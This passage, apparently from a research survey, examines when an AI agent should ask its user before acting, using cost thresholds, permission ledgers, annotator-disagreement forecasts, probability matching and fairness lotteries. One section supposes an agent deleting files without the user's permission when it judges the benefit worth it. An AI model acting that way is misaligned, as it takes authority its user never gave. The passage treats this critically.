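These methods all need someone to supply the costs, and a critic can object that the numbers are guesses. For the file with p = 0.02, the agent should delete it if C = 20, but if C = 200, deleting has an expected cost of 4 and the agent should ask. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on whether losing an old output file is twenty or two hundred times as bad as an interruption, but few users could say which, and different users would give different answers.

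However, the agent only needs to know whether C is above or below the break-even value, c/p, which is 50 in this case. At p = 0.1 the break-even value is only 10, so the agent should ask at both C = 20 and C = 200. Errors in estimating C also add little expected cost when C is close to the break-even value. Suppose p = 0.02, C is really 60 and the agent believes it is 40. The agent deletes the file at an expected cost of 1.2 when asking would have cost 1, so its regret is 0.2. If C is really 200 and the agent believes it is 20, the regret is 3.

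The harm from an unnecessary question is at most c, but the harm from an unnecessary risk has no such limit because C can be very large. When a developer can only give a range for C and the action is irreversible, it makes sense to use the high end. The agent can't be this cautious about every small doubt, because needless questions add up and wear down the user's attention.

Asking in 40% of runs doesn't remove the uncertainty about costs, since that rate is too high if C is 20 and too low if C is 200. With a table of costs, people can at least see the assumption and dispute it. In CATWAY, the cost table is separate from the probability estimates, so an operator who thinks 20 is too low can raise it and recalculate every past decision without retraining.

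Researchers can also measure part of the cost. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives every question a user-attention cost between 1 and 3. The cost starts at 1, and a language model adds up to 1 if the question is hard to read and up to 1 if it isn't worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations, including 60 pairs in which both conversations had the same number of questions. In those 60, leaving out ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. The scores for whether questions were worth asking predicted their judgments almost as well on their own, at 74%, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance. So c varies between questions, and pointless questions are especially tiring. The annotators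 only read the conversations, though, and people who have to answer the questions may feel differently.

Zhang and colleagues also capped the number of questions that eight models could ask in customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Without a cap, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The table compares each cap with unlimited asking.

| Maximum questions | Reduction in attention cost | Task reward lost, in points out of 100 | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
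|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The questions that a cap of three prevented had added only 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention cost. A developer can use this figure as a break-even value without knowing exactly what attention is worth. Only users who would give up more than about two points of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost are better off with the cap. The figure is specific to these tasks, and caps saved much less attention in a separate set of research tasks.

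The same experiments are evidence against one way of applying the value of information. Zhang and colleagues adapted Dong and colleagues' method into a filter for questions. The filter didn't reduce attention cost (30.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.5 without it), and it lowered the reward from 49.4 to 47.4. Simple caps reduced the attention cost to 13.7 on average, with a reward of 44.7. When three GPT models used the filter under a cap, they earned 4.6 points less than with the cap alone at the same attention cost. But the filter measured how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, whereas the original method measures how much the answer would improve the final action. The filter could therefore favour questions like the one about March and April. The results are stronger evidence against poor estimates of a question's value than against the rule itself.

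Under a cap alone, a question about shirt sizes counts the same as a question about an irreversible cancellation. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by exempting exchanges that company policy requires, such as identity checks and confirmations. The agent must complete these however much they burden the user.

### When the agent owes the user a question

Such exemptions reflect another objection to the cost rule, that an agent is sometimes obliged to ask its user whatever the expected cost. At p = 0.02 and C = 20, an agent following the rule deletes the file without asking. The user may be glad the file is gone and still object that the decision was theirs. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting what people want. If an agent predicts its user's wishes almost perfectly, p is close to zero, and under the rule it would hardly ever ask for permission, even though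 confidently predicting that someone would consent is not the same as having their consent.

One solution is to add a penalty, w, for acting without permission. Deleting the file without asking then has an expected cost of pC + w, and the agent should ask when this exceeds c. With w = 1, the agent asks however unlikely the user is to want the file. CATWAY handles authority this way by counting an instruction from an unauthorised person as unsafe, which gives executing it a cost of 20. The robot will therefore carry out an otherwise clear instruction if it estimates the chance that the speaker lacks authority at below 1/19, or about 5%.

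Tang and colleagues reject this approach because a large enough benefit could then outweigh the lack of permission. They treat permission as a constraint, so the agent first rules out every action it has no permission for and then chooses the best of the rest. A ledger records what the user has authorised, for which purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change the ledger, so the agent can't add an entry just because it is confident the user would agree. The agent must also rule out any action whose chance of causing a severe loss is above a set limit, even if the user has permitted it.

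Under this constraint, the agent can still ask for permission, and the value of information can show when asking is worthwhile. Suppose p is again 0.02 and leaving an unwanted file in place has a cost of 3. If the ledger already permits the deletion, the agent can delete the file at an expected cost of 0.4, so asking is worth at most 0.4, which isn't enough to justify the question. If the ledger doesn't permit it, the agent can only ask or leave the file at an expected cost of 2.94. The same question is now worth 2.94, although the agent is just as sure of the answer. Most of that value comes from the permission a "yes" would give the agent rather than from what it would learn.

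The constraint also doesn't require the agent to ask every time. If leaving an unwanted file had a cost of only 0.5, the agent would do better to leave it than to ask. The agent still uses expected cost to choose between asking and leaving the file, but a low expected cost no longer justifies deleting the file without consent.

A penalty for unauthorised action and a strict constraint against it lead to different behaviour in an emergency. Suppose a full disk is about to crash a company's database, the user is asleep, and deleting one old log would prevent the crash. An agent with only the penalty weighs the crash against the missing permission and deletes the log. An agent under the constraint has to let the database crash, unless the user has authorised emergency deletions in advance. A defender of the constraint would say that users can give that authorisation for emergencies. An agent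 with only the penalty will act without permission in situations that aren't emergencies if it overestimates the danger.

There is little evidence on which approach works better. In a survey, Tang and colleagues offer the constraint as a way of analysing the problem, but they don't test it. Derner tested a version of CATWAY that never executed an instruction if the estimated probability that it was unsafe exceeded a fixed limit. The average cost on the household test was 0.278 with the limit and 0.277 without it. CATWAY was already avoiding unsafe instructions, so the limit had little left to prevent, but it also barely raised the average cost. For irreversible actions, a constraint seems the safer choice as long as agents misjudge probabilities and stakes as badly as some of those above. The agent can still choose by expected cost among the actions it has permission to take.

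Someone still has to decide what the user has permitted. "Free up space in the project folder" might allow the agent to delete leftover output, or only to suggest what to delete. If it allows deletion, the agent can go by expected cost; otherwise, it has to ask or leave the files alone. A cost table can't settle which reading is right, but how people understand such an instruction is a factual question, and the annotators' votes are evidence about it.

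## The case for predicting the split and then deciding by cost

If the annotators' votes are evidence, an agent can use them without reproducing the disagreement. It can predict how people would split, use that prediction to estimate the expected cost of acting without asking, and then choose the option with the lower expected cost. For the file in the project folder, it would predict that 40% of people would ask first, but it would ask in every run because asking has the lower expected cost.

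### Two meanings of 40%

Suppose a model puts 40% on "ask" and 60% on "delete". *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers read such numbers in two ways. The 60% can be the model's confidence that "delete" is correct, or the share of people who would give that answer. An even split could therefore mean that both answers are reasonable, or that nobody should trust the model on this case.

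Calibration tests a model's percentages as measures of confidence, across many cases. Of 100 answers that the model gives with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. Testing the percentages as predictions of how people split requires comparing them with the votes of several annotators on each case.

A model can be well calibrated on the majority label without predicting how annotators split, and the reverse is also possible. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where 60% of annotators choose one label and 40% disagree. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, because that label counts as correct, but it shows none of the disagreement. If the model reports 60% instead, it matches the annotators exactly, but it is very underconfident in the majority label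 if it picks that label correctly every time.

Baan and colleagues recommend using the model's probabilities to forecast human answers and estimating the chance of error separately, for instance with a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes. An agent choosing between asking and acting needs both estimates. In the file case, the ask share is 0.4, but the probability that the user wants the file is 0.1. An agent that confused the two would put the expected cost of deleting at 8 instead of 2.

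### From a forecast to an action

The agent, or a separate model, first states a forecast r of the ask share. An evaluator then scores it with a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports the probability it actually holds. One such rule is the Brier score. For each annotator, let y be 1 if they would ask and 0 if they would not. The score is (r − y)², and lower is better. Averaged over a population with ask share s, it comes to

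s(1 − r)² + (1 − s)r² = (r − s)² + s(1 − s)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is r = s. The other term is the matching score with the forecast in place of the asking rate, so the formula that advocates of matching apply to an agent's behaviour can also be used to score its predictions.

Some plausible scoring rules are not proper. If the score were the absolute gap between r and y, a forecaster who knew that s = 0.4 would expect a gap of 0.48 from reporting 0.4 and 0.40 from reporting 0. A related problem affects the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between forecast and observed shares. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting disagreement that used this distance for two of its four datasets. If 20% of people would ask and the panel has three members, there is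 a 51% chance that none of them would ask, so a forecast of 0 has a slightly lower expected distance than a forecast of 20%.

To relate the forecasts to what users want, a developer could run a trial in which the agent asks before every permanent deletion, then group the users' answers by the forecast ask share. The results below are invented and use the earlier costs, c = 1 and C = 20.

| Forecast ask share | Users who wanted to keep the file | Expected cost of deleting | Cheaper action |
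|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.5 | Delete |
| 0.4 | 10% | 2 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 20% | 4 | Ask |

Here p is a quarter of the ask share, so the asking threshold of p = 0.05 corresponds to an ask share of 0.2. The agent always deletes below that share and always asks above it. The developer needs a separate table for each kind of action. Annotators already consider reversibility when they vote, so the same share could correspond to a different p when the agent only moves files to the Trash.

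When the question is about permission, it is better to predict how many people think the instruction covers the action. An evaluator can ask annotators directly whether "free up space" allows permanent deletion. An agent that treats permission as a constraint should not count the deletion as authorised if it predicts that many people would say no.

### How little three votes tell

A forecast depends on the votes a developer uses to train and check it, and many panels are small. Suppose that before the vote, the share of people who would ask is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1 (a uniform prior). If k of n annotators then say they would ask, the share follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, whose mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

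| Annotators who would ask | Estimated ask share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.81 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| 40 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.50 |

If one vote in three is for asking, there is still a 31% chance that most people would ask, which would make the majority label wrong about the population. Small panels also make people look more united than they are. The usual measure of variance, s(1 − s), is a third too low on average with three votes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) raises the same problem for entropy, another measure of disagreement. Baan and colleagues say it is unclear how many annotations are enough.

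These intervals account only for random sampling error. Pochampally reports that the three annotators in DelegationBench were computer-science students with experience of AI, and adding thirty more such students would not show what office staff think.

A rough estimate of the split is a bigger problem for an agent that matches it than for one that minimizes expected cost. In the invented deletion trial, asking has the lower expected cost whenever the share of people who would ask exceeds 0.2. If one of three voters chose to ask, the share is 82% likely to be above that threshold. An agent minimizing expected cost would ask whether the share was 0.3 or 0.6, but an agent that matches would have to ask 30% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

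### Can language models forecast disagreement?

A forecasting model can in principle improve on three raw votes, because it also learns from similar cases. Ni and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, all from early 2025 or earlier, on five datasets about hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. As in Meister and colleagues' tests, models did better when they stated a percentage than when the researchers counted sampled answers. This was true in 92.5% of Ni and colleagues' comparisons, and sampling was better only at predicting the majority label.

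Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve predictions of how annotators would split. Ni and colleagues compared conventional chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers. On cases where annotators split strongly, the reasoning models gave the better forecast in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of cases where two of the models disagreed, the reasoning model usually treated all annotators as applying the guidelines the same way. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that long reasoning mostly determines the final answer and does little to correct the predicted distribution. Asking a conventional chat model to reason step by step did improve its forecasts in Ni and colleagues' tests.

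In the strongly split cases, even the best language model missed by more than 17 percentage points on average on three of the five datasets. A constant forecast of 50% would have missed by at most 17 points, because the minority always made up between a third and a half of the annotators. The comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told that the cases were contested, but an agent wouldn't be told either. Small models that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels often did better. On chatbot answers, the best of them missed by 9 points, compared with 18 for the best language model, but the language models did better on hate speech.

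Putting human labels in the prompt as examples takes fewer resources, but it improved some of Ni and colleagues' forecasts and worsened others. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that four small open models could reflect several perspectives without examples, but often missed part of the range of human judgments when given examples. All of this evidence comes from labelling text, so a developer would have to test separately whether a model can forecast who would ask before deleting a file.

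### Whose answers to forecast

The agent can use the forecast by asking whenever more than a fixed share of people would. Comparing expected costs leads to this rule if the user is like a randomly chosen member of the population. Let s be the share of people who would want a question, c the cost of asking, and w the cost to a user who wanted a question and didn't get one. Acting then has an expected cost of sw, so the agent should ask when s > c/w. With c = 1 and w = 5, it asks whenever more than 20% of people would. The rule is easy to explain, but using the same percentage for every action ignores the stakes. A 20% threshold may be too high for wiping a disk and too low for renaming a draft.

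Another option is to choose the panel deliberately. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that a prediction such as "40% of annotators will say this comment is toxic" isn't enough to decide what a moderator should do, because who disagrees and why also matter. In their system, a practitioner specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six men and six women. A model trained on the annotators' past ratings predicts how each of them would rate a new comment. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and returns the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

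Gordon and colleagues trained the model on a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five annotators on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version that identified annotators only by demographic group was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from modelling individuals. The researchers also had online community moderators choose juries. The 16 juries they analysed changed an average of 14% of the classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators more than usual.

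Later, the three best entries in Leonardelli and colleagues' competition took a similar route, first predicting each annotator's answer and then adding the answers up into a distribution. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of these teams did this by showing a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. But every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether such systems can predict the answers of new annotators.

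For the project folder, a developer might choose a jury of people who share such folders and people who have lost work to a bad deletion. This makes the choice of jurors visible, but someone still has to make it. Gordon and colleagues warn that a practitioner can leave out a relevant group, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. If the jury decides by majority, it can also override the minority's view.

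The agent can instead predict what this particular user would want. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerable if it can answer from a chosen perspective, which here is the user's. What the user wants can differ from what the task requires. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* points out that a task may require an assistant to book an airport ride while the user still wants it to ask first.

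Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested this kind of prediction for online purchases in *Preference Is Not Permission*. Fifteen annotators played a shopper and decided whether an agent should buy an item automatically, confirm first, or not buy it. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's decisions predicted that person's other decisions with a median score of 0.79 (range 0.61 to 0.93). It beat every combination of prompt and language model tested, even the best of 80 chosen separately for each person. But what it learned about someone's limits did not carry over between fashion and hotel bookings. The annotators also judged from profiles the researchers gave them and did not spend their own money.

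Thirty or forty decisions is a lot to ask of a new user, so an agent can start from the population forecast and adjust it as the user makes decisions. Suppose the forecast is 0.4 and the agent counts it as five answers, two of them in favor of asking. If the user then wants a question in four of the first five similar cases, six of the ten answers favor asking, and the estimate rises to 0.6.

### Objections from both sides

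An agent that matches the split sometimes asks when only a minority wants a question, but most of those questions go to users who don't want them. Suppose 10% of people want a question before a certain action. A defender of matching can object that an agent with a 20% threshold never asks, so the minority never gets its way, whereas a matching agent asks in 10% of runs. But if users divide as the annotators did, the matching agent asks a user who wants a question in only 1% of all runs. In 9% it fails to ask a user who wanted a question, and in another 9% it interrupts one who didn't.

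Steering to the user serves this minority better, because the agent can ask the people who want to be asked and leave the rest alone. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred an agent that paused for confirmation at points chosen by a model, but 7 preferred a single check at the end, so one setting would not suit everyone. A minority can also determine what the agent does for everyone if it has more at stake. Raising w from 5 to 20 lowers the threshold from 20% to 5%, and the agent then asks everyone. The objection still holds for people whom the agent can't identify and whose losses the developer underestimates. The agent overrides them every time, although a record of the forecasts would at least let others see how often this happened.

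A cost minimiser objects that the agent doesn't need the forecast if it can infer the user's goals directly. That is correct when the inference is good enough, because other people's votes would then not change the agent's choice. Shimizu and colleagues' results support the objection for users with a few dozen recorded decisions, because the personal model also beat the policies that pooled everyone's labels. But a new user has no such record, and an existing user may have none for a new kind of task. The votes are also still evidence of what an instruction permits.

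The agent can also use the forecast to catch mistakes in its own reasoning. If it is 99% sure that the user would approve a deletion but expects 70% of people to ask first, it may have overlooked something, such as a sign that the folder is shared. A developer can test whether this helps by running the agent with and without the forecast on cases where the users' wishes are known. If the average cost is no lower with the forecast, the developer can drop it.

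## Whether an agent should ever choose at random in proportion to the votes

An agent that matches the ask share has to choose at random whenever the annotators are divided, while one that forecasts the share and compares costs never does. The main objection to matching is that choosing at random can't lower the expected cost and usually raises it.

### Why a mix can't beat the better option

As in the file case, the expected cost at asking rate q is

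L(q) = qc + (1 − q)pC = pC − q(pC − c)

This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. When pC is greater than c, the line slopes down and the agent does best by always asking. When pC is less than c, the line slopes up and the agent does best by never asking. When the two are equal, the line is flat and every asking rate has the same expected cost. A mix can therefore tie with the better option but never beat it. The same is true with more options, because an average of several costs can't be lower than the lowest of them.

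The regret follows directly:

R(q) = (1 − q)(pC − c) when asking is cheaper

R(q) = q(c − pC) when acting is cheaper

In both cases, regret is how often the agent takes the worse option multiplied by how much worse that option is. The table applies the formula to the file in the project folder, with c = 1, C = 20 and an ask share of 0.4.

| Probability that the user wants the file | Regret, always asks | Regret, always deletes | Regret, asks in 40% of runs |
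|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

An agent with an estimate of p can pick the option with the lower expected cost in each row and have no regret, so it doesn't need matching as a hedge, even though matching never does worse than the worse of the two fixed policies.

The proof assumes that p, c and C stay the same however often the agent asks, that each decision can be treated separately, and that costs can be added up regardless of who bears them. Each of the better arguments for randomising drops one of these assumptions.

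### Why people match anyway

Psychologists have studied the same choice in a guessing game. A green light comes on in 70% of trials and a red one in 30%, in random order, and the player earns a small sum for each correct guess. A player who always guesses green is right 70% of the time, while one who guesses green in 70% of trials and red in 30% is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Koehler and James (2014) point out in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* that every guess of red trades a 70% chance of being paid for a 30% chance of the same payment.

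Even when the aim is to agree with people, an agent does better by always taking the majority action than by matching the votes. Suppose an evaluator draws one of the ten annotators at random and checks whether the agent did what that annotator would have done. An agent that always deletes agrees with the annotator 60% of the time, while one that asks in 40% of runs and deletes in the rest agrees 52% of the time. Matching does better only if the score compares how often the agent takes each action with the share of annotators who chose it.

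People still often match their choices to the odds. In one of Koehler and James's experiments, participants saw ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red. For each pair, the experimenter had rolled a die with seven green faces and three red ones to decide which cup would hide a dollar coin. Participants knew the odds and kept every coin they found. The two most common responses were to choose green for all ten pairs and to choose green for seven. Before anyone turned over the cups, the experimenter described both strategies, and over 40% of the people who had matched picked "always green" as the better one. Other participants, who compared the two strategies before playing, were more likely to choose green every time.

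According to Koehler and James, the description of the die makes people expect seven greens and three reds, and they guess in those proportions without considering an alternative. A rival view is that matching is an intelligent response to a world that usually contains patterns. Someone who suspects that every third light is red has a reason to vary their guesses. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found some support for this view in a game with 82 volunteers, of whom 75 gave usable data. Players guessed 200 times which of two film stars' pictures would appear next, and one star appeared 70% of the time. Players who thought they had found a pattern randomised more, although there was no pattern to find. Players who had taken classes in probability and statistics also randomised more, which Lo and colleagues attributed to attempts to beat the game.

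Lo and colleagues ran the game to test an evolutionary explanation by Brennan and Lo. In an example of this explanation, each animal chooses between two actions once in its life. In 70% of generations, action A yields three offspring and action B yields none. In the other 30%, B yields three and A yields none. An animal that chooses A has more offspring on average. But the same action succeeds for every animal in a generation, so a population that always chooses A dies out the first time A fails. A population grows fastest in the long run if its members choose A 70% of the time.

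That result depends on the payoffs. If the wrong action still yields one offspring and the right one yields two, always choosing A does best. Lo and colleagues paid some players two virtual dollars for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, and paid others two for a correct guess and one for a wrong one. As the model predicts, players randomised more when a wrong guess earned nothing. They were still giving up money by randomising, because each player's luck was independent of the others' and nobody faced extinction.

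Matching may therefore have a sensible origin and still be a mistake in a game with known odds and independent trials, as many of the matchers conceded. It also isn't universal. In *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, Murray, Patel and Yee (2015) had three practised observers judge the order of a black and a white spot in visual noise, and repeated some trials exactly without telling them. Someone who matched would often have answered the repeats differently, but the observers were more consistent than that. In earlier experiments, people had also performed better than matching allows. Murray and colleagues leave open whether novices match.

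An agent that suspects a pattern should look for it. If this user keeps files from March and discards the rest, the agent should use a high p for March files and a low one for the others, which still gives one best action for each file.

### When copying a distribution is the goal

Sampling in proportion to human answers is sound in the sense that an agent matching people's action frequencies exactly in each situation gets the same expected utility as they do. *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (Huang and Yuan, 2023) shows in an appendix that a policy's expected utility depends only on those frequencies. The match holds whatever the utility function is, so nobody has to state c or C. For the file, the matching agent's expected cost of 1.6 is the average cost to a user if a randomly drawn annotator handled the job.

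An agent that chooses at random in proportion to the votes is guaranteed to do as well as the people it copies, but no better. Huang and Yuan give the example of a photograph of a dress that people saw in different colours. In one survey, 57% of people saw it as blue and black, 30% as white and gold, 11% as blue and brown, and 2% as something else. The dress was blue and black. A model that gives these answers in these proportions is right 57% of the time, as the people were, while one that always gives the most common answer is right every time. The argument that imitation is safe has the same limit, because copying a panel also reproduces its mistakes.

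The guarantee also holds only if the copy is accurate, and a model's copy may not be. Huang and Yuan trained a small translation model and scored it on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. Human translators scored 42.5, sampling sentences from the model's probabilities scored 5.4, and taking the most likely word at each step scored 25.6. Searching for the most likely whole sentence scored only 8.6, so the learned probabilities were at fault, not only the sampling. A choice between asking and deleting can go wrong in far fewer ways than a sentence can, but a long task involves many such choices.

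Choosing at random in proportion to the votes makes sense for a system meant to reproduce how people vary, such as a simulator of users for testing an agent. Suppose 40% of real users would object if the agent deleted something without asking. If every simulated user behaves like the majority, the test will miss that complaint, so the simulator should object 40% of the time. The agent being tested has no reason to copy those frequencies in its own decisions.

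### Randomising to learn

If an agent will work with the same user again, the answer to a question about this file can also help it with later decisions. Thompson sampling, a well-known method for such problems, uses randomness deliberately. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the quantity it doesn't know, here p. It draws one value at random from that distribution, acts as though that value were correct, and updates the distribution when it learns more.

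The agent asks whenever the drawn value is above 0.05, so its probability of asking equals the probability, on its current evidence, that p is above 0.05. Suppose it started with a uniform prior for p and has asked one user about 20 old output files, of which the user kept one. The probability that p exceeds 0.05 is then 72%, so the agent has a 72% chance of asking about the next file. If it has instead asked about 100 files and the user kept two, both probabilities are 11%.

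Thompson sampling is a kind of probability matching, and it is a real reason to randomise. But it matches the agent's own probability that asking is the better option, and the share of annotators who voted to ask doesn't estimate that probability. The ten annotators could split four to six because they weigh interruptions differently, even when the evidence about this user leaves almost no doubt about which option is better. The asking rate under Thompson sampling also moves towards 0 or 1 as evidence comes in, unless p lies exactly at the threshold, unlike the rate of an agent that matches the votes.

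The agent doesn't need to choose at random even to learn. A randomised plan is an average of fixed plans, so by the same argument as before, some fixed plan does at least as well. Thompson sampling is popular because the best fixed plan is often hard to compute, though in simple cases it is easy. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the user wants to keep every file of a certain kind, and otherwise wants none of them. Deleting one such file has an expected cost of 0.6, and asking has a cost of 1, so the agent shouldn't ask about a single file. If ten such files are on the way, deleting them all has an expected cost of 6, and one question settles all ten, so the agent should ask about the first.

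An agent that asks before deleting a file finds out at once whether the user wants it, without putting the file at risk, while an agent that just deletes it may never find out. Exploration is therefore a reason to ask more often at the start, whatever the annotators would have done. A developer who wants to compare an agent that asks with one that doesn't can also assign users to them at random, so that the two groups are alike, but such a trial usually splits users evenly rather than in proportion to the votes.

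### Opponents who know the rule

Someone who knows an agent's fixed rule can exploit it. Suppose an agent tidies a folder that outside contractors can also write to, and it deletes any file marked "temporary" without asking. A contractor could get a rival's file deleted just by marking it "temporary".

Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose the contractor gains 10 if the deletion goes through and loses 30 if the agent asks and the owner finds out. If the agent asks with probability q, an attempt is worth 10(1 − q) − 30q, or 10 − 40q, which is positive only while q is below 0.25. An agent that asks about slightly more than a quarter of such files, chosen at random, therefore makes the attempt unprofitable. This costs about 0.25 per file, compared with 1 for always asking. The proof that mixing never helps fails here because p is no longer fixed. Some of the labels are false when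 the agent asks less than 25% of the time, but the contractor has no reason to falsify any once it asks more often than that.

The agent has to choose at random in this case, because if it asked about every fourth file in order, the contractor would wait for one of the other three.

But the right rate depends on what the contractor stands to gain and lose, and the votes don't contain that information. With an ask share of 0.4, a matching agent would ask more than it needs to, and with an ask share of 0.1 it would ask too rarely to deter the attack. Randomising also fails if the contractor can retry without penalty. If the agent asks in 40% of runs, there is a 94% chance that at least one of three attempts goes through without a question. If the deletion is also irreversible, the agent should ask every time. The same applies to an impatient user who keeps restarting the task until the agent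 stops asking.

Randomising can also protect a designer who is unsure of C. Suppose p = 0.02 again, and the designer knows only that C is either 20 or 200. If C is 20, always asking has a regret of 0.6, and if C is 200, always deleting has a regret of 3. An agent that asks in five runs out of six has a regret of 0.5 in both cases, and any other rate has a higher regret in one of them. This is an argument for randomising if the designer cares about the worst case and won't assign probabilities to the two values. The rate depends on the two regrets, so it again has nothing to do with the votes. A designer who thinks the probability that C is 200 is more than one in six should have the agent ask every time.

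### Lotteries and fairness

A defender of matching may accept this arithmetic but answer that the lowest total cost isn't everything. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek imagined a rescuer who can save either five people or one man, David. He argued that it would be fair to toss a coin, which gives each of the six the same chance. Saunders, in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases* (2009), defends a lottery in which the larger group has the better chance. In the proportional version, the five would have five chances in six and David one. An agent that asks in 40% of runs because four people in ten would ask is using the same scheme.

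The philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, which Saunders discusses, helps explain the appeal of such lotteries. Broome holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When only one of two equal claims can succeed, a coin toss at least gives both an equal chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". A weighted lottery also lets every person count. If two people are on one rock and one is on another, the first rock has a 67% chance and the second 33%, and adding a person to either rock raises that rock's chances.

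The rescue case and the file case differ in what each side can lose. Saunders assumes that the people are equal in every morally relevant respect, and whoever loses the lottery dies. In the file case, one group risks an interruption and the other risks a loss. Suppose ten users divide as the annotators did, with four wanting the agent to ask and six not. A question costs each of the ten 1, and going ahead without one costs each of the four 5. Always asking costs 10 in total, never asking costs 20, and asking in 40% of runs costs 16 on average. Compared with always asking, the lottery lowers the cost to each of the six by 0.6 and raises the cost to each of the four by 2.4. Fairness to the six does not seem to require that.

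A lottery weighted only by credence in moral theories has the same difficulty as one weighted only by votes, because both ignore the strength of each preference. *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a rule on which a person with 20% credence in Kantian ethics follows it in 20% of cases. In the essay's counterexample, one theory rates punching someone at 0.0002 and not punching them at 0.0001, while every other theory rates punching at 0 and not punching at 1,000. If the draw selects the first theory, the person throws the punch.

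Even when the stakes are equal, a lottery can leave everybody worse off. Saunders describes five people on a ship that breaks up in a storm. Four reach a lifeboat and one is left in the water, with chance deciding who. If rescuers always save the larger group, each of the five had an 80% chance of survival when the voyage began. Under a weighted lottery, each had 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. This is the formula from the guessing game, and it applies to users who are sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. Over time, matching gives each of them what they want less often than following the majority would.

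A lottery is easier to justify when the same person would otherwise always lose. In Saunders's example, David fishes alone every day while the other four always sail together, so a policy of saving the larger group gives him no chance of rescue. Similarly, a user who always wants the agent to ask before a permanent deletion has a fair complaint if the agent follows a rule made for people who don't. But another of Saunders's examples suggests that the agent can usually address this complaint without a lottery. If two hungry people have two loaves, tossing one coin for both loaves gives them equal chances, but giving each person a loaf is better. Deciding whether to ask is more like dividing the loaves than sending the lifeboat, because the agent can ask one user and not another.

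A lottery is still an option when the agent can't divide the benefit and the claims are equal. If two colleagues request the last free meeting room at the same moment, an agent might well toss a coin, with equal chances because there are two claimants. A shared folder is a harder case, because everyone who uses it gets the same treatment. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* grants that a coin toss has some moral value, which might outweigh the value of saving one more person when the groups number 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. By the same reasoning, if pC is almost equal to c, randomising between asking and deleting adds almost no regret, and even a little fairness could justify it. But the user never sees the draw, and may not feel fairly treated by a lottery they didn't know about.

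### Honest votes and bargains

Another advantage of drawing lots is that it gives people no reason to vote dishonestly. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn voters' rankings into a probability for each option. One such rule, which economists call random dictatorship, is to draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Each voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then an honest ballot is best. If everyone voted honestly, an agent using this rule would choose each option with a probability equal to its share of first choices.

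Gibbard studied voting rules under which no voter can ever gain by lying and an option never wins if everybody ranks some other option above it. He proved that, with three or more options, any such rule must amount to picking one voter at random, possibly with unequal chances, and choosing that voter's top option. This is the strongest formal result in favour of choosing in proportion to votes.

Gibbard's theorem gives little support to matching in the ask-or-act decision. With only two options, voters can't gain by lying under majority rule, because a vote can only push the result towards the option it names. The same is true of a rule that asks whenever more than 20% of people would. The theorem becomes relevant if annotators also rank a third option, such as leaving the file alone. Even then, annotators who label cases for pay have little reason to lie, because the outcome hardly affects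 them. Many may also be indifferent between some options, and *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship (following one ballot drawn at random) to voters with ties keeps both its efficiency and its resistance to lying. Gibbard didn't recommend drawing ballots, and he called the rules that satisfy his theorem's conditions "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide.

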